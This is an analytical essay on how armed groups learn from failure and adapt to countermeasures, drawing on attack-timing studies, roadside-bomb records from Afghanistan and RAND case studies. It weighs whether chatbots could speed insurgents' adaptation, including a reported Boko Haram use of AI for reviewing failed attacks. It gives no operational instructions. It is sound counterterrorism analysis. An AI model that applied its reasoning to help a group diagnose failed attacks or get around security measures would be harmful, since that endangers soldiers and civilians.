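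Some of the fall in the medians may come from slower groups dropping out. Fewer than a quarter of the 910 groups made more than ten attacks. If half of all groups always waited 200 days and gave up after five attacks, while the other half always waited 20 days and carried on, the median delay would fall sharply after the fifth attack even though no group had sped up. This can't be the whole explanation, because Clauset and Gleditsch also found a fall among the four groups with the most attacks (the FARC in Colombia, the Taliban, the Basque group ETA and Hamas). Their median delay fell from 433 days after the first attack to four days between the latest two.

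In the worldwide data, growth explains the acceleration at least as well as learning does. Both probably contributed, but attack dates alone can't show how much each did.

The normal pace also differs by type of group. Delays between attacks by the 17 religious groups fell with an exponent of 1.7 ± 0.5, well above the overall figure, so a jihadist group that sped up quickly after getting chatbots might only be following the pattern of earlier religious groups. Groups that first attacked after 1997 also accelerated faster than older ones (1.3 ± 0.2 against 1.0 ± 0.2), though the difference is small enough to be chance. Clauset and Gleditsch wonder whether digital communications helped the newer groups recruit, which would mean that a new technology had already sped up attacks without necessarily making the groups better at them.

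### A model of learning from failure

Neither of these curves singles out failures. Johnson and colleagues counted only fatal days, while Clauset and Gleditsch counted a group's attacks whether or not anyone died. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, looked specifically at runs of failures and asked why some end in success and others don't. Their model, which they published in *Nature*, works as follows:

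1. An attempt has many independent components, each with a quality score between 0 and 1. For the road unit in the earlier example, they might include the hour, the route and the number of guards.
2. For each component, the group looks back over its last k attempts and finds the best version. Its score is x*.
3. The group replaces that version with probability p = (1 − x*)^α, and otherwise reuses it.
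4. A new version takes one unit of time and gets a random score, so it may well be worse. Reusing the old version takes no time and keeps its score.

Here k is the number of past attempts that the group considers, not the total number of attacks as in Clauset and Gleditsch's formula. A higher value of the parameter α makes the group more willing to leave a good component alone.

If α = 0.5 and the road unit's best recent route scores 0.84, the unit replaces it with probability √0.16, or 40 per cent, even though a random new route has only a 16 per cent chance of being better. If the best route scored 0.36 instead, the unit would replace it 80 per cent of the time.

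A group that keeps changing good components needs to remember far enough back to return to them. If the unit remembers its last k attempts, it loses its route when it tries new ones k times in a row and every one is worse. The chance of that is (0.4 × 0.84)^k, or about 11 per cent if it remembers two attempts and 4 per cent if it remembers three. The difference is larger for better routes.

This produces a threshold at k* = 1/α. Below it, the group forgets good versions too soon. Its attempts may improve a little at first, but then the quality stalls and each new attempt takes as long as the last. Above the threshold, attempts get both better and faster. Their duration falls approximately as

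T_n ~ n^(−γ)

where T_n is the time the nth attempt takes, divided by the time the first one took. As k rises from k* to k* + 1, γ rises from zero to α/(α + 1). Remembering still more attempts has no further effect on γ.

With α = 0.5, k* is 2 and the upper threshold is 3. A group that considers three or more past attempts has γ = 1/3, so its eighth attempt takes about half as long as its first (8^(−1/3) = 1/2). An otherwise identical group that considers only one or two never reaches this rate of improvement, and one that considers 30 does no better in the long run than one that considers three.

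The model also explains why runs of failures in the data last longer than they would if each attempt had a fixed chance of success, even though groups seem to improve during them. A group that reuses the best component it knows may be stuck for a long time with one that isn't good enough.

### What the model found in terrorist attacks

Yin and colleagues tested these predictions on US medical research grant applications, start-up companies and terrorist attacks. The terrorism data contain 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations between 1970 and 2017. An attack counted as a success if it killed at least one person, and otherwise as a failure. Groups counted as unsuccessful if they made no further attack for at least five years after their last failure.

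The comparison of timing uses far fewer cases than those totals suggest, with 446 groups that eventually killed someone and 321 that did not. The two kinds of group made similar numbers of failed attacks. In the groups that went on to kill, the intervals between failures shrank, and the second failed attack wounded more people than the first. The other groups showed neither pattern.

*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, the earlier version that Yin, Wang and colleagues posted in 2019, estimates the size of the effect. For terrorist groups that eventually succeeded, it puts γ at 0.67 ± 0.14, using at most the first four intervals because so few groups had longer runs. A second calculation, which compared each group only with itself, gave 0.41 ± 0.17. Under these estimates, the fourth interval would be about 40 per cent and 56 per cent as long as the first,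 respectively. The second estimate is more useful here because it removes permanent differences between fast and slow groups.

The evidence that the two kinds of group diverge early is weaker in the *Nature* version than in the preprint. In the preprint, the difference at the second interval was just statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (P = 0.0499). In the published paper the P value is 0.094, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about nine times in 100 if the groups were alike. The corresponding results for grants and start-ups are much stronger. Given the weak result for attacks, an analyst should not expect to identify a dangerous group from its first two or three.

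Growth could also explain part of this result. The model doesn't include a group's size, and a group that was gaining members would make its second and third attempts sooner. The rise in the number of wounded is some evidence of learning rather than growth, because Clauset and Gleditsch found that larger groups did not make deadlier attacks. But they counted deaths, and the failures in this study by definition killed nobody.

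Defining success is a bigger problem for studies of battlefield adaptation. Yin and colleagues count an attack as a success if it kills at least one person, though they acknowledge that there is no clear definition of a successful terrorist attack. They defend their choice on the grounds that 84.7 per cent of the attacks were assassinations, bombings or assaults, which they treat as aimed at people. Yet 84 per cent of ETA's attacks in Clauset and Gleditsch's data killed nobody, and ETA is unlikely to have regarded nearly all of those as failures. The definition can also overstate an insurgent army's success. When the Boko Haram group sent 200 fighters and lost 60 of them, the attack would have counted as a success if they had killed a single soldier.

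### Which part of the process a chatbot might change

A chatbot that helps a group review its past failures might raise k, the number of attempts the group takes into account. Neither the terrorism data, which end in 2017, nor the Boko Haram interviews test this hypothesis, but it is plausible for Boko Haram, whose AI units could store what the group learned from earlier attacks.

If the hypothesis is right, the same chatbot might help one group a great deal and another not at all. A group with α = 0.5 that stagnates when it remembers two attempts would improve steadily if it remembered three, but going from three to 30 would make no lasting difference to its speed.

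Groups that already learn well may have little to gain. If the successful terrorist groups were above the upper threshold, a γ of 0.67 would mean that α was about 2, and a γ of 0.41 would mean that it was about 0.7. In either case, considering two or three past attempts would have been enough, and most commanders can remember that many without a computer.

Better records might not raise k much, because Yin and colleagues use k to cover several kinds of forgetting, including past experience losing its value when circumstances change. Security forces respond to tactics they have seen before, so a complete archive of old attacks may contain plans that no longer work.

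A chatbot might help more with judging past attempts than with remembering them. In an extended version of the model, Yin and colleagues add a parameter, δ, for how reliably someone recognises the best earlier version. When δ is zero, the choice is random. A chatbot that correctly identified which part of a plan had failed would in effect raise δ, while a confident wrong diagnosis would lower it.

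A chatbot could also suggest better replacements, whereas the model gives every new component a random score. The trench story seems closer to this, since the chatbot helped turn the commander's idea into something the mechanics could try. A tool that improved new ideas could help even a group with a poor memory improve faster.

### Why attack intervals are a poor measure of adaptation

If b rose from 0.5 to 0.7 after a group got chatbots, the tenth interval would fall from 32 days to 20. The interval would fall just as much if the group had 58 per cent more cells, each working at its old speed. A new source of explosives or more frequent army patrols might have the same effect.

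A change of tactics can also alter the intervals between attacks, whether or not it is an improvement. In the earlier example of ten attacks by 20 men replacing one by 200, an interval of 60 days would drop to six, and the curve would show faster improvement even if the small attacks achieved nothing. The men who could not cross the trench stopped to modify their motorcycles and practise, so learning may have delayed their next attack.

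Intervals between fatal days reflect insurgents' success a little better than intervals between all attacks. Johnson and colleagues left out non-fatal incidents because these happened almost every day. If insurgents attack once a day, an increase from one to three in the number of attacks per 100 that kill a soldier shortens the average interval between fatal days from about 100 days to about 33. But that proportion could rise because insurgents built better bombs or because soldiers moved to more exposed positions. Data on individual bombs can separate some of these causes.

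The same formula also fits campaigns in which learning is an unlikely explanation. Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson (2018), in *Quantitative patterns in drone wars*, applied it to drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. The exponent b was at first large and positive, then large and negative. If learning explained this change, the operators would have had to learn how to carry out strikes and then forget. The researchers instead attribute the pattern to the resources and political constraints of the side flying the drones, and note that the decline is consistent with the closure of a main drone base in 2011.

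Artificial intelligence could speed up attacks even if armed groups learn nothing from failure. Clauset and Gleditsch argue that groups can't mass-produce terrorism because people have to plan each attack around a particular target. They thought even cyberattacks would probably not be scalable "without advances in general artificial intelligence". If a chatbot now does some of that planning, the same number of people could attack more often while repeating their old mistakes.

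Even a real change would be hard to detect in one group's record because delays between attacks vary so much. In the distribution that Clauset and Gleditsch fitted, about two-thirds of delays fall between a tenth of the typical value and ten times it. For a typical delay of 35 days, that range is from three or four days to nearly a year. Some of this spread comes from differences between groups, but a few quick attacks after a commander starts using a chatbot would still be weak evidence that the chatbot sped up the group.

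The curves also start at a group's first attack, whereas the adaptation lag starts at a setback. Suppose an army introduces a countermeasure after a group's 30th attack, and the group needs four months to find a way around it. An analyst would want to measure that delay, but it appears as a single point above a curve fitted to 100 attacks.

An analyst can at least use such a point to decide where to look. Johnson told Scientific American that points far from the main curve might be noise, or might mean that a group had changed its personnel or acquired better information or technology. To find out which, a researcher would need to know which weapons the group used before and after the gap, and what the army had done to stop them.

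## Roadside bombs and countermeasures in Afghanistan

Coalition forces in Afghanistan recorded where and when they encountered roadside bombs, and whether each one exploded. Unlike the intervals between attacks, these records can show whether the bombs kept working as the coalition improved its defences. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) found that a bomb was about as likely to explode in 2014 as in 2006, and concluded that the insurgents had kept pace with the coalition's very expensive countermeasures.

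The United States set up the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in 2006 to lead its effort against improvised explosive devices (IEDs). Trebbi and colleagues put US spending on counter-IED research and development at roughly $4 billion a year, and the cost of bomb-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan at another $50 billion from 2007. JIEDDO also spent $2.3 billion on jammers that blocked some radio triggers, but the insurgents switched to a different kind of trigger.

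The detonation rate of roadside bombs seems to have stayed roughly flat. The reason is much less certain, because Trebbi and colleagues had no records of which countermeasures reached which units, or when.

### A contest in which each side learns from the other

In the model, the insurgents have an attacking capability, AC, and the government has a defensive capability, DF. The insurgents' chance of success in period t is:

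AC_t ÷ (AC_t + DF_t)

The two capabilities change from one period to the next:

AC_t = α·AC_(t−1) + γ·DF_(t−1) + I^A_t

DF_t = α·DF_(t−1) + ρ·AC_(t−1) + I^G_t

Here α is the share of a side's capability that carries over, and I^A and I^G are the two sides' new investments. The insurgents learn from the government's previous defences at rate γ, and the government learns from the insurgents' previous attacks at rate ρ. A new jammer therefore protects convoys now, but it also lets the insurgents study what they have to get around.

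Suppose the insurgents start with a capability of 40 and the government with 60.

| Stage | Insurgents (AC) | Government (DF) | Insurgents' chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the countermeasure | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| After the countermeasure | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| After the insurgents adapt | 60 | 90 | 40% |

The time between the second row and the third is the adaptation lag.

With α at 0.9 and γ at 0.1, the insurgents would keep 36 of their 40 points and learn 9 from the government's 90, so they would have to invest 15 to reach 60. If a chatbot doubled γ by helping them understand the countermeasure, they would need to invest only 6. The model can't predict how many weeks they would save, because it assumes that learning takes effect one period later, and a period could be a week or a year.

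Trebbi and colleagues solve the model for two periods. Both sides start with no capability, and each decides how to divide a fixed budget between the periods. The insurgents' chance of success stays constant only if

ρ/γ = (Y^G/Y^A)²

where Y^G and Y^A are the government's and the insurgents' budgets. If the government has 1.5 times the insurgents' budget, for example, it has to learn 2.25 times as fast as they do for their chance of success to stay at 40 per cent.

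This condition comes from each side's incentive to hold back early. Insurgents who face a government that learns quickly don't want to reveal their best methods too soon, so their success starts low and rises later. A rich government may also hold back, because large early defences would teach the insurgents a great deal. If it does, their success starts high and then falls. The two incentives cancel out only at the ratio above. In this model, the insurgents' success rises when the government has a large enough advantage in learning, so an analyst can't tell from the trend alone how fast the insurgents learn.

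The model also fits the war poorly if one takes its budgets literally. In the second period, the insurgents' chance of success is their share of the two budgets combined. A government that outspent them 100 to one would limit that chance to about 1 per cent, but roughly 40 per cent of the events in the Afghan records were explosions. The model gives both sides the same return on spending, whereas a dollar evidently bought the insurgents far more capability than it bought the coalition. The model is more useful for illustrating how learning could offset spending. The regressions don't estimate α, γ or ρ.

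### What happened to the bombs

The records come from US Central Command and cover January 2006 to November 2014. They give each event's location to within several metres and its time to within the hour. Of the 94,679 events, 36,681 were detonations, 43,420 were planted bombs that troops found and neutralised, and 14,578 were discoveries of caches of bombs or bomb materials. Detonations made up 39 per cent of all events and 46 per cent of those involving planted bombs.

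Trebbi and colleagues estimated how the chance of an explosion changed over time, allowing for differences between areas and between months of the year. The month matters because nearly all full-time fighters, including the most capable bomb-makers, left for Pakistan in winter. For planted bombs, the chance rose by an estimated 0.2 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 0.2 points. Over the whole period, the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 5. When the caches are included, the range includes a fall of about 7 points, so the evidence against any real improvement in clearance is stronger for planted bombs than for the full set of events.

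Trebbi and colleagues also fitted a logit, another standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and found a small but statistically significant rise, from about 37 to 40 per cent. The linear model shows a rise of similar size, but it is not statistically significant because that model allows for similarities among bombs in the same area. The logit's margins of error appear to treat every bomb as independent. The linear model's approach seems right, since the same few people may have laid many of the bombs in one valley.

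Coalition forces did not become clearly better at surviving explosions. If 30 per cent of the bombs that exploded against them killed or wounded somebody in 2006, the estimated trend implies 32.5 per cent in 2014, and that rise could be chance. Explosions did become more harmful to Afghan forces.

Trebbi and colleagues checked these results by calculating weekly rates for each district. The detonation rate was again flat, except in versions that also controlled for the year, where it rose significantly. Those versions deserve little weight because they already control for the week of the year, and the year and week together determine the date, leaving no separate trend to estimate.

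The findings changed little between the working paper and the journal article, but the claims about them became more cautious. The 2017 abstract attributes the flat rate to insurgents' innovations, citing qualitative evidence. Trebbi, Weese and colleagues acknowledge in a 2018 revision of *Insurgent Learning* that "we cannot prove quantitatively that insurgents learned to defeat new American technology". They had spent more than two years trying to get data on countermeasures declassified, but the data were too sensitive to release.

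The published article, *Insurgent Learning* by Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2020), describes the flat rates only as "consistent with insurgent learning" and adds a comparison of what innovation cost each side. Its online supplement, *Appendix for Insurgent Learning*, expands the weekly analysis from 24,603 to 28,162 district-weeks. The implied rise in the detonation rate over the whole period falls from about 1.5 percentage points to about 1, still indistinguishable from no change.

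### Other explanations for a flat rate

The rate may have stayed flat because both sides adapted quickly, or because the countermeasures never worked and the insurgents learned nothing.

Trebbi and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the equipment was useless on arrival, and they give some good examples. Canadian troops found that one type of armoured vehicle resisted the usual bombs until the Taliban began using more powerful ones. When the coalition sent large numbers of metal detectors, the Taliban built bombs that were harder to detect, and the coalition responded with radar in 2010. These cases show that some countermeasures worked and that insurgents adapted to them. They don't show how typical this was, and people are more likely to record a dramatic series of moves and countermoves than a device that never helped anyone.

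The Afghan police provide a rough comparison, because their equipment changed little. In the 2018 revision, the chance that an explosion killed or wounded somebody rose by about 2.1 percentage points a year when the target was the police, and by 0.6 points when it was coalition forces. One would expect this pattern if the bombs were improving and the coalition's armour offset most of the improvement. It is probably the study's best statistical evidence that the bombs got better. But the police may also have taken on more dangerous work as foreign troops left, which would have raised their casualties even if the bombs had stayed the same.

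The overall casualty rate can mislead when the mix of targets changes. Suppose an explosion causes casualties 30 per cent of the time against coalition troops and 75 per cent of the time against Afghan soldiers in ordinary trucks. If coalition troops fall from 80 to 20 per cent of targets, the overall rate rises from 39 to 66 per cent, although neither group has become more vulnerable. A similar shift in targets happened after 2010, so Trebbi and colleagues estimate a separate trend for each type of target.

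The records identify a target only when a bomb explodes, so researchers can't calculate the detonation rate separately for each type of target. If jammers made attacks on coalition convoys hopeless, the insurgents might have planted their bombs for less protected Afghan units instead. The overall detonation rate could then have stayed flat even though the jammers protected the convoys very well.

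Reporting may also have changed. Some bombs explode unnoticed or hit civilians who never report them. Trebbi and colleagues expect that reporting improved over the years, which would add explosions to the record and lower the measured clearance rate. They say this makes it more surprising that the rate did not fall. But it seems to weaken their case, because if the measured rate stayed level despite better reporting, the coalition may have been clearing a growing share of the bombs.

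The appendix covers other reporting problems, such as Afghan forces hiding attacks in which they suffered casualties, and records getting worse as the coalition handed over to them between 2012 and 2014. According to the appendix, missing attacks wouldn't affect the results, because the analysis uses the outcome of each recorded bomb rather than the number of attacks. This is true only if the missing bombs were about as likely to have exploded as the recorded ones. If a jammer stops a bomb as a convoy drives past and nobody finds the bomb afterwards, the failure may never be recorded.

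The argument also assumes that the coalition's investment in countermeasures kept rising until the end of the period. Wyoming Public Media (2011) put JIEDDO's budget for that year at $2.8 billion, below the $4 billion a year that Trebbi and colleagues give for the whole period. The two figures may not cover the same programmes, but coalition troops were certainly leaving by the later years. The model implies that bombs become more effective when a government cuts its investment and the insurgents carry on as before.

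Insurgents with more money, for example from a good poppy harvest, could also have paid for better bombs and more spies even if their earlier attacks had succeeded. Sonin and Wright (2024), in *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics*, studied the effect of rebels' resources using differences in how suitable Afghan land was for growing opium. They found that better-resourced rebels carried out more operations and improved their tactics through technological innovation.

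Together, the examples and the police comparison make it likely that insurgents adapted to many countermeasures. The flat rate is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because many other things could have kept it flat.

### Whether the bombs or the countermeasures won

Shell (2017), a US Navy bomb-disposal officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, gives a different account of the same contest in *How the IED Won*. By his figures, the share of bombs that troops found and cleared rose from 40 per cent in the earliest months of the two wars to 60 per cent by the end of 2011.

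This seems to contradict the finding that clearance did not improve, but both could be right if most of the improvement came before 2006. The two accounts start at different times. The war began in 2001, but Trebbi and colleagues use records that begin in 2006. They argue that the coalition took several years to organise its response and that its rate of learning levelled off around 2006.

Shell also compares how many bomb attacks it took to cause one casualty. In Iraq the number rose from five to 20, so the average attack caused 75% fewer casualties. In Afghanistan it fell from 14 to 11 by 2010, so the average attack caused about 27% more.

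The Iraqi figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that insurgents soon cancel out countermeasures. Shell credits armour and jammers with much of the improvement in Iraq. Insurgents there had a strong incentive to get around both, but they evidently did not fully recover their earlier effectiveness. Afghanistan may have been different because its terrain made heavily armoured vehicles harder to use. Whatever the reason, analysts should not assume that insurgents normally adapt as fast as they did in Afghanistan.

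Even so, Shell thinks the countermeasures ultimately failed. JIEDDO aimed to make the bombs so costly and risky to use that insurgents would switch to something else, and they never did. He cites a $265 device that could disable a $525,000 vehicle. At $265 each, the bombs needed to cause one casualty in Iraq would have cost $1,325 at first and $5,300 after the improvement, which is still very cheap for an insurgent group. War on the Rocks' *Ghosts of the Road* (2025) similarly argues that the countermeasures never closed the gap in cost and risk between the two sides.

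Trebbi and colleagues roughly estimated what the coalition spent in Afghanistan for each casualty-causing attack its countermeasures prevented. If coalition casualty rates would otherwise have risen as those of the Afghan police did, the countermeasures prevented 849 such attacks. They take $80 billion as a reasonable lower bound on the total cost, or about $94 million per attack prevented. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison with the police and excludes any benefit from bombs that the countermeasures stopped from exploding.

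The countermeasures clearly saved lives, particularly in Iraq, but bombs remained a reasonable choice for insurgents. In Afghanistan, coalition troops also became safer because Afghan forces took their place. Shell reports that bomb attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124 per cent in 2012, the year those forces took the lead.

None of this shows how quickly the insurgents adapted, because a cheap bomb can be worth using even if its makers take two years to overcome each countermeasure.

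### What individual records could reveal about speed

Yearly averages can hide large differences in how quickly insurgents adapt. Suppose the coalition introduces one countermeasure every January, and each one cuts the insurgents' success rate from 40 to 31 per cent until they adapt. Their average for the year is about 35 per cent if they take six months to adapt, and about 38 per cent if they take two. In both cases the average stays the same from year to year, so a chart of yearly averages for the whole war would show a flat line.

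A chatbot that cut the lag from six months to two would therefore raise the yearly average by only three points. Better weather or a shift towards easier targets could raise it as much. In weekly records, the shorter lag would appear as a much shorter dip after each countermeasure.

Muthukrishnan (2019), in *Insurgent_Learning_Capstone*, a student project at the University of Chicago, looked for drops in the share of roadside bombs that the coalition cleared, using 468 weeks of data. The share rose early in each fighting season and then fell back, which Muthukrishnan interprets as insurgents adapting to new clearance methods. The yearly cycle could just as well come from fighters and bomb-makers returning in spring. The project can't separate the two explanations because it did not use the dates of any countermeasures.

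An analyst who knew when a countermeasure reached each district could measure how long the detonation rate stayed down there. Districts that had not yet received it would provide a comparison for seasonal effects. If the rate returned to its earlier level after five months in one district and after only one month in the next, the insurgents' workaround had probably spread from the first to the second.

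An analyst would need roughly 440 planted bombs before the countermeasure and 440 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 40 to 31 per cent. The records contain about 170 planted bombs a week for the whole country, so three weeks on each side would be enough if every unit got the new equipment at once. A typical district with any activity had only three or four recorded events a week, so it would need more than two years on each side. The insurgents might have adapted several times by then, so the analyst would have to combine data from many districts.

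Researchers can also use individual records to see which part of an attack has changed. In Panjwai, a district near Kandahar where the Taliban had been strong, more than half of the planted bombs exploded in 2007, but only about a quarter did by 2012 or 2013. The bombs that exploded were as harmful as before. Trebbi and colleagues connect the decline to residents turning against the Taliban, since soldiers can easily clear a bomb once somebody tells them where it is. A better bomb design would have done little to solve that problem.

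The clearance rate in Panjwai improved for several years while the number of attacks stayed high. Measuring the insurgents' progress by the time between attacks would have suggested they were doing well.

The missing countermeasure dates are probably in military files, since someone had to ship the equipment and train soldiers to use it. Analysts with access to those files could match the dates to the bomb records and publish only the lags, without revealing which devices had worked.

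## How armed groups invent, copy and fail to adapt

Few armed groups have left records precise enough for researchers to time their responses to a countermeasure. Researchers have had more success identifying what slowed particular groups. This matters for judging chatbots, because advice can speed up a group only if a lack of advice is slowing it down. A group that has lost its best engineers, or whose members are afraid to meet, may gain little from a better plan.

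Brian Jackson led two RAND studies of the subject. The first, a 2005 study of organisational learning, compared the Provisional IRA, Hizballah, the Southeast Asian jihadist group Jemaah Islamiyah, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the radical environmentalist movement. *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007) examined how the IRA, Jemaah Islamiyah, Palestinian groups and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka responded to surveillance, jamming, barriers and other defences.

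The researchers relied heavily on published accounts and on interviews with police, military and intelligence officials, so their information came largely from the groups' opponents. They also chose the groups in the 2005 study because they were known for innovation. The obstacles they describe slowed even groups that were good at learning, but we can't infer from these cases how fast an ordinary group adapts.

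### Hands-on skill

The IRA's main difficulties with mortars came after it had the plans. Early versions threw shells far off course, sometimes into schools and residential areas, and some shells exploded in the tube and killed the men firing them. The group's engineers revised each new version based on how the last one had performed. RAND reports that early in the campaign, the IRA's own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did.

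A chatbot might have helped the engineers interpret some of these failures, but they would still have had to build and fire each new version, and the group would still have faced the consequences when a shell hit a school.

Kenney, who disputes that the internet can replace training camps, has also studied drug trafficking. In *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), he argues that Colombian traffickers could often adjust faster than the government agencies pursuing them, partly because the traffickers' decisions passed through fewer layers. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, an essay on the Islamic State's use of new technology, Broekaert and Clarke cite Kenney's view that groups prioritize learning by doing.

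A trafficking network that sends a shipment every week finds out about 50 times a year whether its method still works, while a cell that attacks once a year has to rely on what it remembers or has read. RAND suggests that groups that fight continually may be much better at gradual improvement than groups that attack only occasionally. Boko Haram attacks often, so its commanders already had much experience to learn from before anyone introduced them to chatbots.

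Because so much skill depends on particular people, a group can get worse at something it used to do well. The Islamic State made its vehicle bombs increasingly lethal through trial and error in Iraq and Syria. Their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many skilled engineers had died, according to Broekaert and Clarke. Republican groups that broke away from the IRA recruited some of its members, but police technical experts told RAND that some of these groups were going back to simpler methods because they could not carry out the more advanced ones.

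The IRA had mixed results when it lost specialists. It relied on one American engineer to develop an anti-aircraft missile and lost the early work when the authorities arrested that engineer. The authorities also captured Gabriel Cleary, the IRA's director of engineering, in 1987, but the group kept introducing better mortars during his five years in prison, evidently because other members knew enough to continue.

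The members of the IRA's South Armagh brigade, one of its most capable units, had worked together for many years on the Irish border. The brigade made fewer mistakes and suffered fewer arrests than the IRA's other brigades. RAND treats this stability as a source of the brigade's skill. That skill may also have kept the brigade together by helping its members avoid arrest.

A chatbot can replace some of what a dead engineer knew if the knowledge is general or somebody wrote it down. It can't watch a novice at work and stop him before he makes a mistake. RAND uses the term "absorptive capacity" for a group's ability to use new knowledge, which depends mostly on what its members already know. Experienced mechanics can tell which of a chatbot's suggestions are sensible, but they need its help least.

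Even a rich group can fail at this stage. Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily on biological weapons and collected a wide range of scientific literature, but it tried to learn the practical side on its own, and most of the programme failed. RAND published that judgement in 2005, long before novices could ask an AI system for help with laboratory work. RAND's evidence about mechanical skills, such as building and firing a mortar, is probably less dated.

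### Finding out what went wrong

Secrecy makes it harder for a group to learn from its own mistakes. The IRA reorganised into small cells for security, but people kept moving between cells because they had to pass on some kinds of knowledge in person. Patrizio Peci, a leader of Italy's left-wing Red Brigades, recalled that when the group had few members, they discussed every mistake that had led to an arrest. They discussed much less as the group grew and divided into compartments. A larger group may therefore share less of its experience, even though it has more to learn from.

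Local freedom can partly make up for this. The IRA's central council did not fully control its cells, which tried unusual operations such as sinking coal ships and attempting to bomb targets from the air. According to RAND, the leadership was more likely to justify a damaging experiment than to punish the people responsible. The same freedom let some cells sabotage negotiations by attacking while the leaders were talking. Boko Haram's central AI units may instead discourage commanders from trying things the specialists have not approved.

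Sometimes a group does not know why a method has stopped working. RAND describes a period when the IRA's bombs were not detonating as planned and the group had no practical way to find the cause. It eventually solved the problem by trial and error, which took considerable time and effort.

Suppose a failure has six equally likely causes and a cell can test one a month. A cell working alone would take 3.5 months on average to find the right one. Three cells that divided the causes equally and shared their results would take 1.5 months on average. A chatbot that correctly narrowed the list to two causes would also reduce the lone cell's average to 1.5 months, without anyone risking a meeting. If the chatbot left the true cause off the list, the cell would spend two months testing the wrong causes and take 4.5 months on average in total.

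In this example, the chatbot saves time on average if its list includes the true cause more than a third of the time. Two causes picked at random would include it exactly a third of the time, so even a mediocre chatbot could help. But the chatbot needs some information about the cause, and if the army has introduced a secret device, the cell may have nothing useful to tell it.

The historical evidence is weakest on how armed groups judge whether an operation succeeded and how those judgements change what they do. RAND found that the open literature was largely silent on both, although writers had paid a lot of attention to how groups gathered knowledge. RAND does report that the IRA and Jemaah Islamiyah reviewed their operations afterwards. Both did so long before chatbots existed, so Boko Haram's reviews of failed attacks may owe less to AI than its former members suggest.

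A group also needs somewhere to test its ideas. The 2005 RAND cases appeared to divide between groups that had a refuge where they could experiment away from direct pressure and groups that did not. The Boko Haram riders could dig trenches and practise jumping them because nobody interrupted them. A cell hiding in a city flat could have made much less use of the same advice.

### Copying another group's methods

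A group with the right contacts may not have to solve a problem itself. Jemaah Islamiyah's ties with al-Qaeda gave it opportunities to learn about explosives. When jamming interfered with Hizballah's radio detonators, its state sponsors supplied more effective ones. The IRA faced the same problem and had to adapt its own equipment. If Hizballah recovered sooner, that would be weak evidence of how well either group learned.

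Contacts alone may not be enough, since Horowitz found that the spread of suicide attacks also depended on how much an organisation had to change. The idea of a suicide attack is easy to understand, but an organisation has to find and prepare people who are willing to die. RAND adds that the organisation has to build a separate structure to preserve what it learns, because the attackers don't come back. The Tamil Tigers' leader was reportedly reluctant to approve suicide missions by trained divers because the group would lose their skills.

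The IRA had expert bomb-makers, and its members could have read about suicide bombing in newspapers, so a lack of information does not explain why the group never adopted the method. It sometimes forced other people to drive bombs to their targets instead.

Boko Haram learned to use chatbots from the allied foreign jihadists who trained its commanders. An isolated group might have taken much longer to see what the tools were good for.

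RAND found that armed groups could easily write down simple changes in behaviour and pass them on, whereas new weapons required expertise, money and experiments under local conditions. Several of the simple changes appeared in all four groups it studied. This limits what a chatbot can add, because its advice is easiest to act on when a group only has to change its behaviour, and groups have often found those changes without it.

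A method that works in one country may be useless in another. The IRA taught its members to resist interrogation for seven days because UK law allowed police to hold suspects that long without charge. The training would have been much less useful where police could hold suspects longer. A chatbot that draws on accounts of earlier wars could easily recommend a method that depended on conditions that no longer exist, and its user might not know enough to notice.

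Adopting drones seems to require less organisational change than adopting suicide attacks, since a commander can buy a drone and give it to a few men. Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whose work Broekaert and Clarke summarise, attribute the spread of such tactics to easily obtained technologies with civilian uses. The Islamic State used drones to drop explosives, to observe during artillery and vehicle-bomb attacks, and as a central part of its propaganda. It did this without a state sponsor, but assembling armed drones required considerable technical skill.

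Broekaert and Clarke describe how armed groups typically adopt a new technology. The first experiments are often flawed. The group then refines its tactics while manufacturers improve the product, until effective use rises sharply and security forces begin to respond. If a group's drone attacks improve over two years in which its commanders also start using chatbots, some of the improvement may come from better commercial drones and could easily be credited to the chatbots by mistake.

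### Cheap methods and outside pressure

Many researchers think armed groups are conservative and prefer methods that are cheap and dependable. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman (2007), who apply ideas from crime prevention to terrorism, proposed that attackers look for weapons that are multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Audrey Kurth Cronin has a similar list for new technologies. In Broekaert and Clarke's summary, groups typically adopt those that are accessible, fairly inexpensive, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, and sold in ordinary shops.

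These lists are plausible but largely untested, and they include so many criteria that almost any choice can be explained after the event. They do fit the radical environmentalists, who mostly kept to vandalism, arson and other simple attacks. Many of their recruits had no experience of violence, and the movement had no central organisation to train them.

A chatbot meets most of the criteria, which may partly explain why Boko Haram's leaders took to it. Its weakest point is probably reliability. But the criteria concern what groups adopt, and a group can adopt something cheap and convenient without getting much better at fighting.

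Pressure can overcome this conservatism. The IRA turned to mortars after stronger defences made bases and police stations difficult to attack with its usual weapons. A writer quoted by RAND attributes its later use of snipers to the army's success in jamming radio-controlled bombs. In *Tactical Diversity in Militant Violence* (2018), Horowitz, Evan Perkoski and Philip Potter used two large data sets and found that militant organisations facing more government repression and more competition from rivals tended to use a wider range of tactics.

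It is hard to tell whether the crackdown or the varied tactics came first, because a government may crack down hardest on a group that already attacks in many ways. A wide range of tactics also does not mean that a group responds quickly, since it could add one new method every five years and eventually look diverse.

Broekaert and Clarke sum up the case for innovation as "adapt or die". This is bound to look true of the best-known groups, because many that failed to adapt disappeared before anyone studied them closely. RAND's examples include the Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, which had about 100 members and was active for two years but never learned how to keep going after the authorities captured its leaders. Another, Black Star in Greece, used only two kinds of simple attack and showed neither the interest nor the ability to develop others.

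A chatbot would probably not have saved either group. The Bolivian fighters needed new leaders the others would follow, and Black Star does not seem to have been looking for new methods.

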